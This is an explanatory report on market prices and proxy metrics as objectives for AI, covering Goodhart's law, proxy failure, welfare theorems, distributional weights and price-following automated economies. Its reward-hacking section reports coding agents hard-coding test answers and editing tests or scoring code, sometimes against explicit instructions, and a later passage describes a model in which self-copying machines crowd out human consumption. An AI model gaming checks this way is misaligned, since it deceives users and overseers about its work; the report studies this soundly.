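# Market Prices and Proxy Metrics as Objectives for AI

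## The basic ideas of objective, proxy and price

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on its own needs a way to rank its possible actions. Its designers usually give it a quantity to increase, called its objective. A computer must be able to calculate this quantity, which might be a game score, a count of clicks or a sum of money. Most of what people want from the system, such as good health or fair decisions, is hard to measure directly, so designers choose a measurable proxy. Economists have long used one such proxy, the market price, which covers an enormous range of the things people want. Whether prices, costs and other proxies can serve as objectives for AI depends partly on how markets work and partly on what happens to any measure when a capable system optimizes for it.

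### Objectives and proxies

An AI system can be given an objective during training or afterwards. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation. Training then adjusts the system's policy (its way of choosing actions) to increase the total reward it can expect to collect. For chatbots, the reward function is often learned too. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward.

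After training, the objective may be an instruction. For example, a user may tell an agent to make the tests pass, or to earn as much profit as it can this quarter. An instruction leaves more room than a formula for both good sense and misreading, because the agent interprets it using everything it learned earlier.

In both cases the number or sentence differs from what its author cares about, which is called the true value whether or not it can be measured. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. A full reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and much else, and many of these are hard to measure, let alone trade off against one another.

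Some of the reasons for using a proxy instead of the objective itself are practical. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points to shortages of time and money, and to outcomes that arrive too late. The editors of a scientific journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet, so they rely on a handful of reviewers. *Building less-flawed metrics* cites the h-index as an example of convenience. The index scores a scientist by the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Its inventor recommended it as easy to compute, and the citation database already existed. Ease of measurement strongly influences which proxies people use, even though it is a poor guide to importance.

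### Why no objective covers every case

Employers faced this problem long before programmers did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the two parties perfectly, but nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, thinking through and drafting the terms costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which looks complete, makes no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

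Each of these obstacles has a counterpart in reward design. Designers overlook situations, limit engineering effort, and want some qualities that current techniques cannot teach a system to recognise. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract who expect to know more later may leave terms open and renegotiate. A developer may likewise release a system with a rough reward and plan to revise it, accepting that the system will act on the rough version in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

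Contracts nevertheless work tolerably well because law and custom add implied terms to the written ones. A reward function by itself has no implied terms. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward function leaves out vases, the robot will knock it over. A human mover whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, because he expects to pay for the breakage, lose future work, or at least feel ashamed.

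It is less clear how far this argument applies to present systems. It dates from 2018 and best fits a machine that learns only from its reward. A language model is trained on human writing that often mentions vases, and it can usually state a task's implied terms when asked. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) nevertheless extends the comparison to language models, because developers still cannot list every situation or translate complex human values into a reward. The behaviour of coding agents also shows that a model that can state an implied term does not always act on it.

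### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of automated tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing a program that solves the problem, or by writing one that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The second program is useless on any other input.

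*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes several developers' models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that agents hard-code test answers, sometimes against explicit instructions that they mention in their written reasoning. In the contract comparison, those instructions were an express term that the agent broke, so a fuller specification would not by itself have been enough. The rate of cheating is not fixed, however. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

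### What Goodhart and Strathern said

The general suspicion of targets is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting a target for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust explained some of this, but the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He has since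 described it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *Improving ratings* (1997), her paper on the audit of British universities. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability, and applied it to examinations. She argued that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

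The two sentences make different claims, though people treat them as versions of one law. Goodhart predicted that the relationship between two quantities, money and income, would weaken for anyone who tried to use it for control. Strathern described how a single measure loses its power to tell cases apart. Her sentence also allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to". Neither sentence, read literally, implies that pursuing the target makes matters worse. For example, degree results could stop distinguishing between students in a year when every student learned more.

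AI researchers usually mean something stronger. LessWrong, a forum where AI alignment is much discussed, has a reference page called *Goodhart's Law* that describes a proxy that stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for options that score well. The page gives the story of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and turned out large numbers of tiny ones. This report uses "proxy failure" for cases like this, where raising the proxy ends up lowering the true value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that weaken the link between proxy and goal, but a weaker link doesn't always lead to proxy failure, because the result can still be better than before.

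### Three ways a proxy can track a value

When someone defends a proxy, M, by saying that it tracks the true value, V, they can mean at least three things.

1. Correlation: in past data, cases with a higher M tended to have a higher V.
2. Local tracking: from where we stand now, a small increase in M raises V.
3. Tracking under maximisation: choosing the option with the highest M leaves V higher than it is now.

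Correlation does not guarantee local tracking, because the two quantities may have a common cause. Children in homes with many books may do better at school, yet giving a family more books may change nothing. Local tracking does not guarantee tracking under maximisation either, because V may rise with M at first but end up lower than it started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formally distinguishes correlation, which describes observed outcomes, from maximisation, which compares the consequences of policies, including untried ones. The policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. But tracking under maximisation, as defined above, requires only that V end up higher than it is today.

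Average highway speed looks like a sensible proxy for short commutes, because on an ordinary day people get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested this proxy in a simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. As long as the self-driving cars imitated normal human driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars only to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic already on the highway flowed freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

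The true value in this experiment was total commute time with a minus sign in front, so scores closer to zero are better. Human-like driving scored about −2,280, while maximising average speed scored about −57,380, some twenty-five times worse. Average speed was correlated with the true value but tracked it very badly under maximisation. Local tracking seems to have survived, meaning that average speed was still a useful guide near normal behaviour. When Laidlaw and colleagues again rewarded speed but penalised the cars for drifting into situations that are rare in ordinary driving, the score improved to about −1,150, not far from the −930 that the cars reached when trained on commute time directly.

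Laidlaw and colleagues build their formal definition on this pattern. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some baseline way of behaving, and reward hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up with less true reward than the baseline gives. This definition covers only proxy failure, so it is narrower than common usage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts any case in which an agent gets a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. An agent that fakes one test out of fifty and does honest work on the rest has hacked its reward in this wider sense, even though its user may still be better off than before.

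A stricter standard for a proxy is that no increase in it, from any starting point, ever lowers the true value. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable and show that few proxies qualify. If the system can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy qualifies only if it amounts to the true reward on another scale, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference. More proxies can qualify when the system has only a limited set of policies to choose from. Designers use proxies because they can't write down the true reward, so they can rarely meet this standard. The practical question is how far a system can optimise a particular proxy in a particular setting before the true value falls.

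### Prices as a special kind of proxy

Average speed and the h-index became proxies because somebody proposed them, whereas a market price emerges from the trades of many people. Each person who buys bread has weighed it against whatever else the money would buy, and the purchase shows that they were willing to pay at least the price. Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something, depends on wealth as well as need.

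This origin makes prices attractive as objectives. They already exist for a wide range of goods and services, in a single unit, so a system can compare a tonne of steel with an hour of nursing. They also do not depend on one designer's foresight. Economists can cite a theorem that trade in ideal markets leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

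But a price that a system tries to raise is a proxy like any other, so the three tests apply to it. Suppose a firm tells an agent to get the highest possible price for its product. In past data, better products may well have sold for higher prices, and a small improvement that raises the price may well please customers. But an agent with enough money and reach could also raise the price by buying up every rival product and locking it in a warehouse, which would hurt customers.

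Costs can fail as proxies in the same way. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a controller gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy emphasised saving money on insulin. That proxy correlated with patients' health under the baseline treatment policy, but maximising it lowered the health score from about −72,600 to about −599,000.

So the case for prices as objectives cannot rest on their record as measures. What does a price measure, and whose wants does it miss? Can an objective simply tell an AI system to follow prices, and can a prohibition take the form of a cost? Why does selecting by a proxy weaken its link to the goal, and when does leaving a value out of the objective seriously harm that value? Some evidence now exists on how AI agents behave when told to make a profit, and on whether competition and customers restrain them. Similar questions arise for clicks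 and approval as measures of welfare, and for betting odds and test scores as measures of truth. The most awkward question may be what happens to this approach if putting a price or a score on something changes how much people value it.

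## What a market price measures and what it leaves out

### Knowledge that no planner holds

Market prices draw on facts that millions of people hold separately and that no designer could gather when writing an objective. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the best-known case for prices on this basis.

A planner can get scientific knowledge by hiring experts. But much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change quickly. Statistics also leave them out, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They still need some information about the rest of the economy, which they can get from prices.

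If someone finds a new use for tin or a large tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less tin and switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of these manufacturers need to know what happened or where. Hayek likened prices to "a system of telecommunications" that lets producers respond to such changes by watching a few dials.

More computing power would not by itself make market prices unnecessary, because it does not supply facts that nobody has recorded. AI assistants and cheap sensors may, however, record far more of these facts than anyone could in 1945. Hayek also argued that even a planner with complete data would have to attach a number to each scarce resource, reflecting its importance for everything else. In optimisation, this number is called a shadow price, the value of one more unit of the resource. The planner would therefore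 end up calculating something much like prices.

In Hayek's tin example, manufacturers cut back in the same way whether the new buyers make medical equipment or fittings for yachts. The price reflects what those buyers will pay, but Hayek's argument does not address whether their purpose is worth the cutbacks.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists have a separate result about outcomes. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply equals demand in every market. By the first welfare theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out the classical assumptions before extending the theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI):

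- Markets are complete, so everything that matters to people's welfare has a price or an assigned owner.
- Nobody is large enough to move prices.
- People have well-defined preferences, which the market itself does not alter.
- No transaction affects outsiders in ways that its price omits.
- People are locally nonsatiated, meaning that a small change to any bundle could always make it slightly better for them.

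For the proof, let p be the equilibrium prices, x the bundle a given person buys, and p·x its cost. Suppose another feasible allocation, which gives each person a bundle y, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who prefers y to x must have been unable to afford y, or they would have bought it. For them, p·y is greater than p·x.
2. Anyone who likes y exactly as much as x must find that y costs at least as much. If y were cheaper, they could have afforded something close to y that they liked better than x.
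3. Adding everybody up, the new allocation costs more in total than the equilibrium one.
4. But firms have already chosen the most valuable production possible at these prices, so no feasible allocation can cost more in total. This is a contradiction, and the supposed improvement cannot exist.

These steps don't measure how well off anyone is or compare one person with another. That makes the theorem very general but limits its conclusion. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping the others would mean taking something from that person.

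### The marginal buyer

Suppose a shop has three generators to sell after a storm, and five households would pay at most $900, $600, $400, $300 and $100 for one. Any price between $300 and $400 sells exactly three, so say the price is $350. That is close to the most that the marginal buyer, the household that only just finds the purchase worthwhile, would pay. Together, the three buyers would have paid up to $1,900, but they spend $1,050.

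If the first household needed electricity for a relative's ventilator and would pay $9,000, the price would stay at $350. A price is therefore a poor guide to total value. It is a much better guide to the value of small changes, since the households would lose $400 of value with one generator fewer and gain $300 with one more. This is the local tracking introduced earlier. A system that uses prices to value large changes can go badly wrong. For example, it might value the loss of a town's whole water supply at the few cents per bucket that residents pay when water is plentiful.

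A market price does not show whether a household that would pay only $100 for a generator has little use for one or has very little money.

### Why richer buyers count for more

A competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility (a number for how well off each person is). Each person's weight is 1/λ, where λ is the extra utility that person would get from one more dollar. A person keeps buying a good until the utility of the last unit equals λ times the price. The utility of the last unit, divided by λ, therefore equals the price, which is the same for everyone who buys the good.

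A planner would reach the same condition by maximising the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by 1/λ, as long as extra units bring less and less benefit. The planner's shadow prices would then equal the market prices. Economists call the 1/λ multipliers Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi. A rich person usually gains less from an extra dollar than a poor person, so their λ is smaller and their weight is larger. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common simplification, λ is 1 divided by wealth and the weight equals wealth, so a person with $100,000 gets a hundred times the weight of a person with $1,000.

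The effect shows up in a single sale. Suppose two people want the last dose of a medicine, and the dose adds an amount b to the utility of whoever takes it. A buyer with wealth w will pay up to the price P at which buying and not buying are equally good:

ln(w − P) + b = ln(w), which gives P = w(1 − e^−b).

The first buyer has $100,000 and would benefit slightly (b = 0.01), so the formula gives a top bid of $995. The second has $1,000 and would benefit a great deal (b = 0.5), but can bid only $393. The first buyer gets the dose, although it would help the second fifty times as much. The second buyer can't bid more than the $1,000 they own, however large the benefit, and to outbid $995 they would need a benefit about 530 times as large as the first buyer's.

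Defenders of markets reasonably reply that forbidding a sale in order to help the poorer person can hurt them. Suppose the poorer person already owned the dose. By the same utility function, they would sell it for anything above $649, and the richer person would pay up to $995, so a sale at $800 would make both better off. On this view, the problem is who owned what at the start, and the remedy is to move money. The second welfare theorem supports this position. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, it shows that markets can bring about any Pareto efficient outcome after a suitable redistribution of initial wealth.

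The reply holds only if someone actually pays the poorer person. When a pharmacy owns the dose and sells it to the higher bidder, the poorer person gets neither medicine nor cash. An AI system that chose between patients by willingness to pay would still record a gain of $995 against $393. Cost-benefit analysis has traditionally done the same, counting a change as an improvement if the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose, whether or not the winners compensate them.

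### Distributional weights

Governments can correct for differences in wealth by giving a dollar more weight when it goes to someone poorer. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights that make a recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare at any income. Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* uses the term "utility-weights" for weights that correct this bias in willingness to pay. Their aim is to measure benefits accurately, so even someone who doesn't particularly value equality has a reason to use them.

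In the medicine example, the right weight is 1 divided by wealth. The weighted bids are then about 0.01 and 0.39, so the poorer buyer's is 40 times the richer buyer's. The true ratio is 50, because the weights are exact only for small payments and $393 is a large part of the poorer buyer's $1,000.

The current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power 1.3. Both incomes are adjusted for household size. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Analysts who apply the weights must also show the unweighted figures.

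The exponent measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for comparing present with future benefits, and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Across that range, the weight for a group on half the median income runs from 2 to 2.8, which is enough to change the ranking of some projects.

The United States adopted weights in 2023 and dropped them in 2025. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to agencies on analysing regulations, offered a formula of the same form with an exponent of 1.4. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, instructed OMB's director to revoke that version and restore the 2003 one. The White House lists 12 February as the date of the memorandum that did this. In April the director,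 Russell Vought, used *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) to replace the companion circular on federal programmes, which had included the same weights, with its 1992 text.

The economist Joseph Cordes reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), he argues that a weighted total blends efficiency with fairness, so a reader cannot tell which of them produced the result. He thinks analysts should report total costs and benefits, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. According to ATAP, Australia's transport appraisal guidelines, the consensus there has also been to describe distributional effects without weighting them.

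Cordes also doubts the psychology behind the weights. A person may value each extra dollar less as they grow richer, but it does not follow that a rich person values a dollar less than someone poorer does. This objection applies to the medicine example too, since "fifty times less" assumes that both patients' benefits lie on one scale. But an unweighted total also compares people, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. That assumption seems harder to defend than almost any of the proposed exponents.

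Another objection is that weights can favour wasteful ways of helping. Under the 2023 American formula, with a median income of $75,000, a dollar to a household on $25,000 counted as about $4.66. That weight would justify charging median households up to $4,660 to protect a possession worth $1,000 to the poorer household, although that household would rather have $2,000 in cash.

Analysts also need to know who ends up with the benefit, which can be hard to establish. In Cordes's example, the cost of a rule that makes producers cut carbon emissions may fall on their workers, through lower wages, or their customers, through higher prices. The British Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers the same difficulty for benefits that pass from one market into another. A faster train service to a poor district, for example, may raise rents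 there, so landlords collect much of the gain.

An AI system that tried to correct prices by itself would have the same difficulty, because the correction depends on how rich the affected people are, and a price doesn't include that information.

### Externalities, missing markets and market power

Wealth weighting occurs even in a perfect market. Real markets also violate the theorem's assumptions, which distorts prices in other ways. HM Treasury tells analysts to start from market prices but lists the situations in which they should not rely on them.

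An externality is an effect on third parties that the price of a transaction leaves out. Suppose a factory earns $100 from a batch of goods while its smoke does $300 of damage to a laundry next door. If the laundry paid the factory $200 to skip the batch, each would be $100 better off. Two neighbours might make this deal, but thousands of people breathing the smoke rarely do. The proof of the first welfare theorem fails here at its first step, which assumes that people could have bought any improvement they were able to pay for, because nobody sells the laundry cleaner air. Goods with harmful side effects are therefore too cheap and people buy too many of them, so economists often propose taxing the harm.

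Some things have no market. Nobody can buy a stable climate for one household, people who will be born in 2100 cannot bid for one today, and animals cannot bid for anything. Appraisers sometimes estimate a missing price from behaviour, for example by comparing the prices of houses near a park with those of similar houses further away, or by adding up the time and fares visitors spend to reach a free beach. When such data are lacking, they ask people what they would pay, but HM Treasury warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. All of these methods estimate willingness to pay, so they favour the rich just as market prices do. A park, for instance, raises house prices more where buyers have more to spend.

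Pollution makes a price understate what producing another unit would cost society, but market power makes it overstate that cost. If the only supplier of a drug can make a dose for $10 and charges $40, a patient who would pay $25 goes without it, although a sale at $20 would benefit both sides. No general adjustment to prices can fix both errors, so somebody has to find out what has gone wrong in each market.

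Buyers also misjudge goods. If a product harms its users more than they realise, they pay too much for it, so its price overstates its benefit to them.

HM Treasury does not let monetary values settle a decision. Analysts may not reject a project merely because its benefit-cost ratio (its benefits in money divided by its costs) falls below a threshold. Even a project with a ratio below one may be worth doing, because some of its benefits may be impossible to express in money. This safeguard depends on an official who considers more than the ratio, and an AI system whose objective is such a number has no built-in equivalent.

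### When AI does the buying

So far, the buyers have been people who know roughly what they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents shop on people's behalf. An agent has only an incomplete description of what its owner wants, for the same reasons that contracts and reward functions are incomplete, so some of its purchases will be mistakes.

An agent's errors have two effects. Even if prices stay the same, the owner gets a worse bundle of goods, as if they had chosen carelessly themselves. The errors of many agents together may also shift demand, and with it prices, so that prices no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh find that this second effect is ruled out if each buyer is too small to influence prices and the agents' errors are independent and average zero.

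How closely the average order matches what households want depends on whether their agents' errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 kilograms of coffee a year, and each household's agent typically orders about a kilogram too much or too little. If the errors are independent and average zero, they almost cancel, and the average order is typically off by only 10 grams, or 0.1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by about 316 grams, or 3%, and adding more households hardly reduces the error. Even when the errors are independent and the market price is accurate, a household that wanted 10 kilograms may receive 9.

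Hadfield and Koh give theoretical conditions but do not measure whether real shopping agents meet them. Independence looks like the harder condition to meet, because millions of agents may run on a handful of models. If a model acquired a bias in training, perhaps towards one online marketplace, every copy would share it. Outsiders who learned to manipulate one copy could probably manipulate the rest. Markets of human shoppers have shared errors too, because people follow fashions and respond to the same advertisements.

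AI buyers could also make prices more informative. They can compare far more offers than a person would, with almost no effort, which brings markets closer to the theorem's ideal. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes lower market prices by enough to leave consumers better off overall. The evidence they review on sellers is less encouraging, because pricing algorithms in experiments have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners.

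In a model by Ely and Szentes, machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This is only a model, and it relies on a strong assumption that the mutants are undetectable. But it describes markets that keep working while producing nothing people want, which is a warning for proposals to let AI systems follow prices, such as David McAllester's automated economy.

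### The theorem with AI agents in it

Perrier asks what conditions the first welfare theorem needs to hold in an economy with AI agents. In the classical version, the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare counts, and machines are only tools. Perrier adds people's rights and freedom of choice to the things that affect their welfare, and requires each of those things to have a price, an assigned owner or legal protection. With further conditions on AI agents, the classical proof still works. The conclusion is still only a form of Pareto efficiency, so the patient with $100,000 still gets the medicine.

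One of the further conditions concerns delegation. Let W be the owner's welfare, U the quantity that the agent maximises, and D = U − W the gap between them, with both on the same scale. Let a be the affordable bundle that is best for the owner, and c the one that the agent picks. Since the agent prefers c, U(c) is at least U(a). Writing U as W + D on both sides and rearranging gives a limit on the owner's loss:

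W(a) − W(c) ≤ D(c) − D(a) ≤ 2 × (the largest size of D on any affordable bundle).

If the agent's score is always within 5 points of the owner's welfare, the owner loses at most 10 points. This guarantee requires the gap to be that small on every affordable bundle, including strange ones that nobody has ever bought. Average speed in the highway simulation would not have met this requirement, because it was a useful guide only near normal driving. A larger budget makes more bundles affordable, which can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it.

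If one agent hires a second, which hires a third, the gaps along the chain may accumulate or partly cancel.

Perrier's theorem requires every gap to be zero or to carry a cost that leads the agent to make a choice the owner would have made. Liability, audits or disclosure of how the agent was trained might impose such a cost. But the condition comes close to assuming that someone has already solved the alignment problem. It describes what a successful arrangement would achieve, but not how to build one.

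Perrier describes a second kind of failure, an autonomy externality, in which an action changes someone's freedom of choice, beliefs or preferences through a channel that no price or rule covers. In Perrier's example, a company sells a useful service cheaply and also runs a system that shapes its customers' attention and desires. The market for the service clears, but customers may still end up worse off. Like the factory's smoke, this harm is left out of the price, but it also alters the preferences that economists would normally use to calculate the damage.

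Verification can also fail. If AI can produce convincing certificates for fake goods as easily as for genuine ones, buyers cannot tell them apart, and both sell at the same price, which does not reflect the value of either.

When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, although a particular market may still be efficient. Economists could object that delegation, manipulation and fraud are ordinary market failures with ordinary remedies. Perrier largely accepts this, but replies that AI makes them more common and larger, because agents are cheap and companies can deliberately engineer preferences. The argument is theoretical, so it would take empirical evidence to show how often real markets with AI agents fail in these ways.

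## Objectives that tell an AI to follow prices

A price can enter an AI system's objective in two ways. It can be a weight, so that each extra loaf or haircut the system supplies is valued at what people will pay for it. It can also be a target the system must reach, as when someone tells it to make a good that costs one cent. The first idea has a long history in the theory of central planning. The second comes from a thought experiment on an internet forum, and its problems appear sooner.

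### Consumption weighted by price

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) imagines an economy in which machines do all the work of production, including management. People still shop, and their purchases serve as votes on what the machines should make. The economy's goal is to maximise people's consumption, weighted by market price.

McAllester takes the weights on different goods from shoppers, which answers an old difficulty in planning. In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a method for getting the largest weighted total of outputs from limited resources. But a planner needs the weights first. As Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, somebody has to decide how many towels to give up for more nappies. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies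 to a towel, and producing as many such sets as possible, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he admitted that mathematical models described industry better than consumers' wants, and that this made the objective hard to choose.

Let x_i be the amount of good i left for consumers after subtracting what production uses, and let p_i be the price at which consumers buy exactly that amount. McAllester counts a plan as optimal if no small change that the available resources allow would add value at current prices, meaning that Σ p_i dx_i ≤ 0 for every feasible change dx. Prices shift when quantities do, so the system has to measure them again after each adjustment.

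### Shadow prices for ore and steel

Consumers in such an economy buy tools but not the ore and steel that go into them, so ore and steel have no market price. Kantorovich's duality theorem gives each of them a price. In an invented example, an economy has 12 units of ore. Two units of ore make one unit of steel, and one unit of steel makes one tool, which sells for $10 no matter how many are made. The economy could also make pots, at 3 units of ore each, but nobody has ever offered one for sale.

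Under the current plan, all the ore becomes 6 units of steel and then 6 tools, worth $60 in total. One more unit of ore would yield half a tool more, so the shadow price of ore is $5. One more unit of steel would yield one more tool, so the shadow price of steel is $10. At these prices, both processes in use break even. The steelmaker turns $10 of ore into $10 of steel, and the toolmaker turns that steel into a $10 tool.

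By the theorem, a plan passes McAllester's test if and only if there are nonnegative shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a process in use made a profit at those prices, running it a little faster would add value, and if it made a loss, running it a little slower would add value.

The shadow prices also set an upper limit on the value any plan can achieve. No process adds value at these prices, so the output can't be worth more than the ore, which is worth 12 × $5 = $60. The 6 tools reach that limit. Similarly, *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) shows that in markets that pair up two sides, the lowest such limit always equals the highest achievable total.

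Kantorovich called shadow prices "objectively-determined valuations" and hoped to use them to delegate decisions. A steelmaker that knows the shadow prices of ore and steel can serve the whole plan by maximising its own profit. McAllester notes the irony that a Soviet economist showed central optimisation to be essentially equivalent to a free market of competing agents. An automated economy could in principle use either system. In practice, Soviet enterprises were held to actual prices, and Kantorovich warned that a single branch that switched to shadow prices would come into conflict with other branches.

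Delegation doesn't make the calculation easier, because somebody still has to find the shadow prices. Shalizi starts from an estimate that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. Counting each product separately in 1,000 places, so that a coat in Smolensk is distinct from the same coat in Moscow, gives 12 billion variables. With the best methods of 2012, a problem with a thousand times more variables took about 30 billion times as long to solve, or about a thousand years instead of one second. Computing only the prices was no faster. Better computers and algorithms will have reduced that time. McAllester's economy would also avoid solving the whole problem at once, because it would improve its current plan in small steps.

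### Goods that are not on sale

Small steps can miss large improvements. McAllester values a good that nobody can buy at $0, because it has no market price. In the example, a pot-maker would spend $15 on ore and get nothing for the pot, so the process stays idle and the $60 plan passes the test. But if people would pay $18 for a pot, turning all the ore into 4 pots would bring in $72.

When a good has no known price, human firms guess. An entrepreneur who suspects that pots will sell for $18 pays $15 for the ore and, if the guess is right, keeps $3. Kantorovich's equivalence between a planner and competing firms therefore covers only goods whose prices are already known, and much of what real firms do is discover the prices of other goods. An automated economy could copy them by making trial batches, but it couldn't use existing prices to decide which of the millions of possible goods to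 try or how much to spend on the trials.

Even a correct price may not lead a system to the best plan. Suppose the pot-maker must use 1 unit of ore to heat its kiln before it makes any pots. The first pot then takes 4 units, worth $20, and loses $2. Three pots would take 10 units and bring in $54, and the remaining ore would make a tool, for a total of $64. A system that tried one pot and saw the loss would go back to making tools. Start-up costs like this are common. Shalizi's example is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel and pilots however few people are on board. No general method finds the best plan when such costs matter. Markets also handle them imperfectly, and often end up with monopolies.

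McAllester acknowledges that a plan can pass the test and still be far from the best, and that putting a new good on sale might improve it. So the test is a version of the local tracking described earlier. It can show that no small change among goods already on sale would help, which is useful but much weaker than showing that the economy is optimal.

### Following prices and maximising revenue

McAllester's test measures the value of a small change while holding current prices fixed. The phrase "consumption weighted by price" sounds more like an instruction to maximize the total of each quantity times its price. The difference is serious for a system big enough to move prices, though harmless for a corner shop.

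Another invented example has one good that costs nothing to make. If q units are for sale, the price is p = 10 − q dollars. Total value is the most buyers would have paid for the units they get, which is 10q − q²/2 dollars.

| Units sold | Price | Revenue | Total value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 | $25 | $37.50 |
| 8 | $2 | $16 | $48 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $50 |

A system that follows prices keeps producing as long as the price is above zero, because somebody values the next unit at that price. It stops at 10 units, where the price reaches zero. A revenue maximiser stops at 5, because beyond that point it loses more from the lower price on every unit than it gains from the extra sale. If 8 units already existed, it would hold back 3. Its revenue would rise by $9, and buyers would lose $10.50 of value.

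In symbols, a small increase in output changes revenue by p dq + q dp. The price-following test keeps only the first term. McAllester writes the goal as the sum of prices times quantities but applies the test as though prices were fixed weights. If a programmer copied the formula literally and let the system anticipate its own effect on prices, the system would act as a monopolist.

The same pattern holds when production has costs. If each unit costs $4 to make, a price follower produces until the price falls to $4, which happens at 6 units, and it breaks even, as the duality theorem requires. A profit maximiser makes 3 units and sells them at $7 each. The socialist economists Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange proposed price following as a rule for state-owned firms. Friedman describes their scheme in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. A planning board announces prices,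 and each firm produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. A private firm under perfect competition does the same because it is too small to affect the price, and Lerner and Lange wanted large firms to behave that way too.

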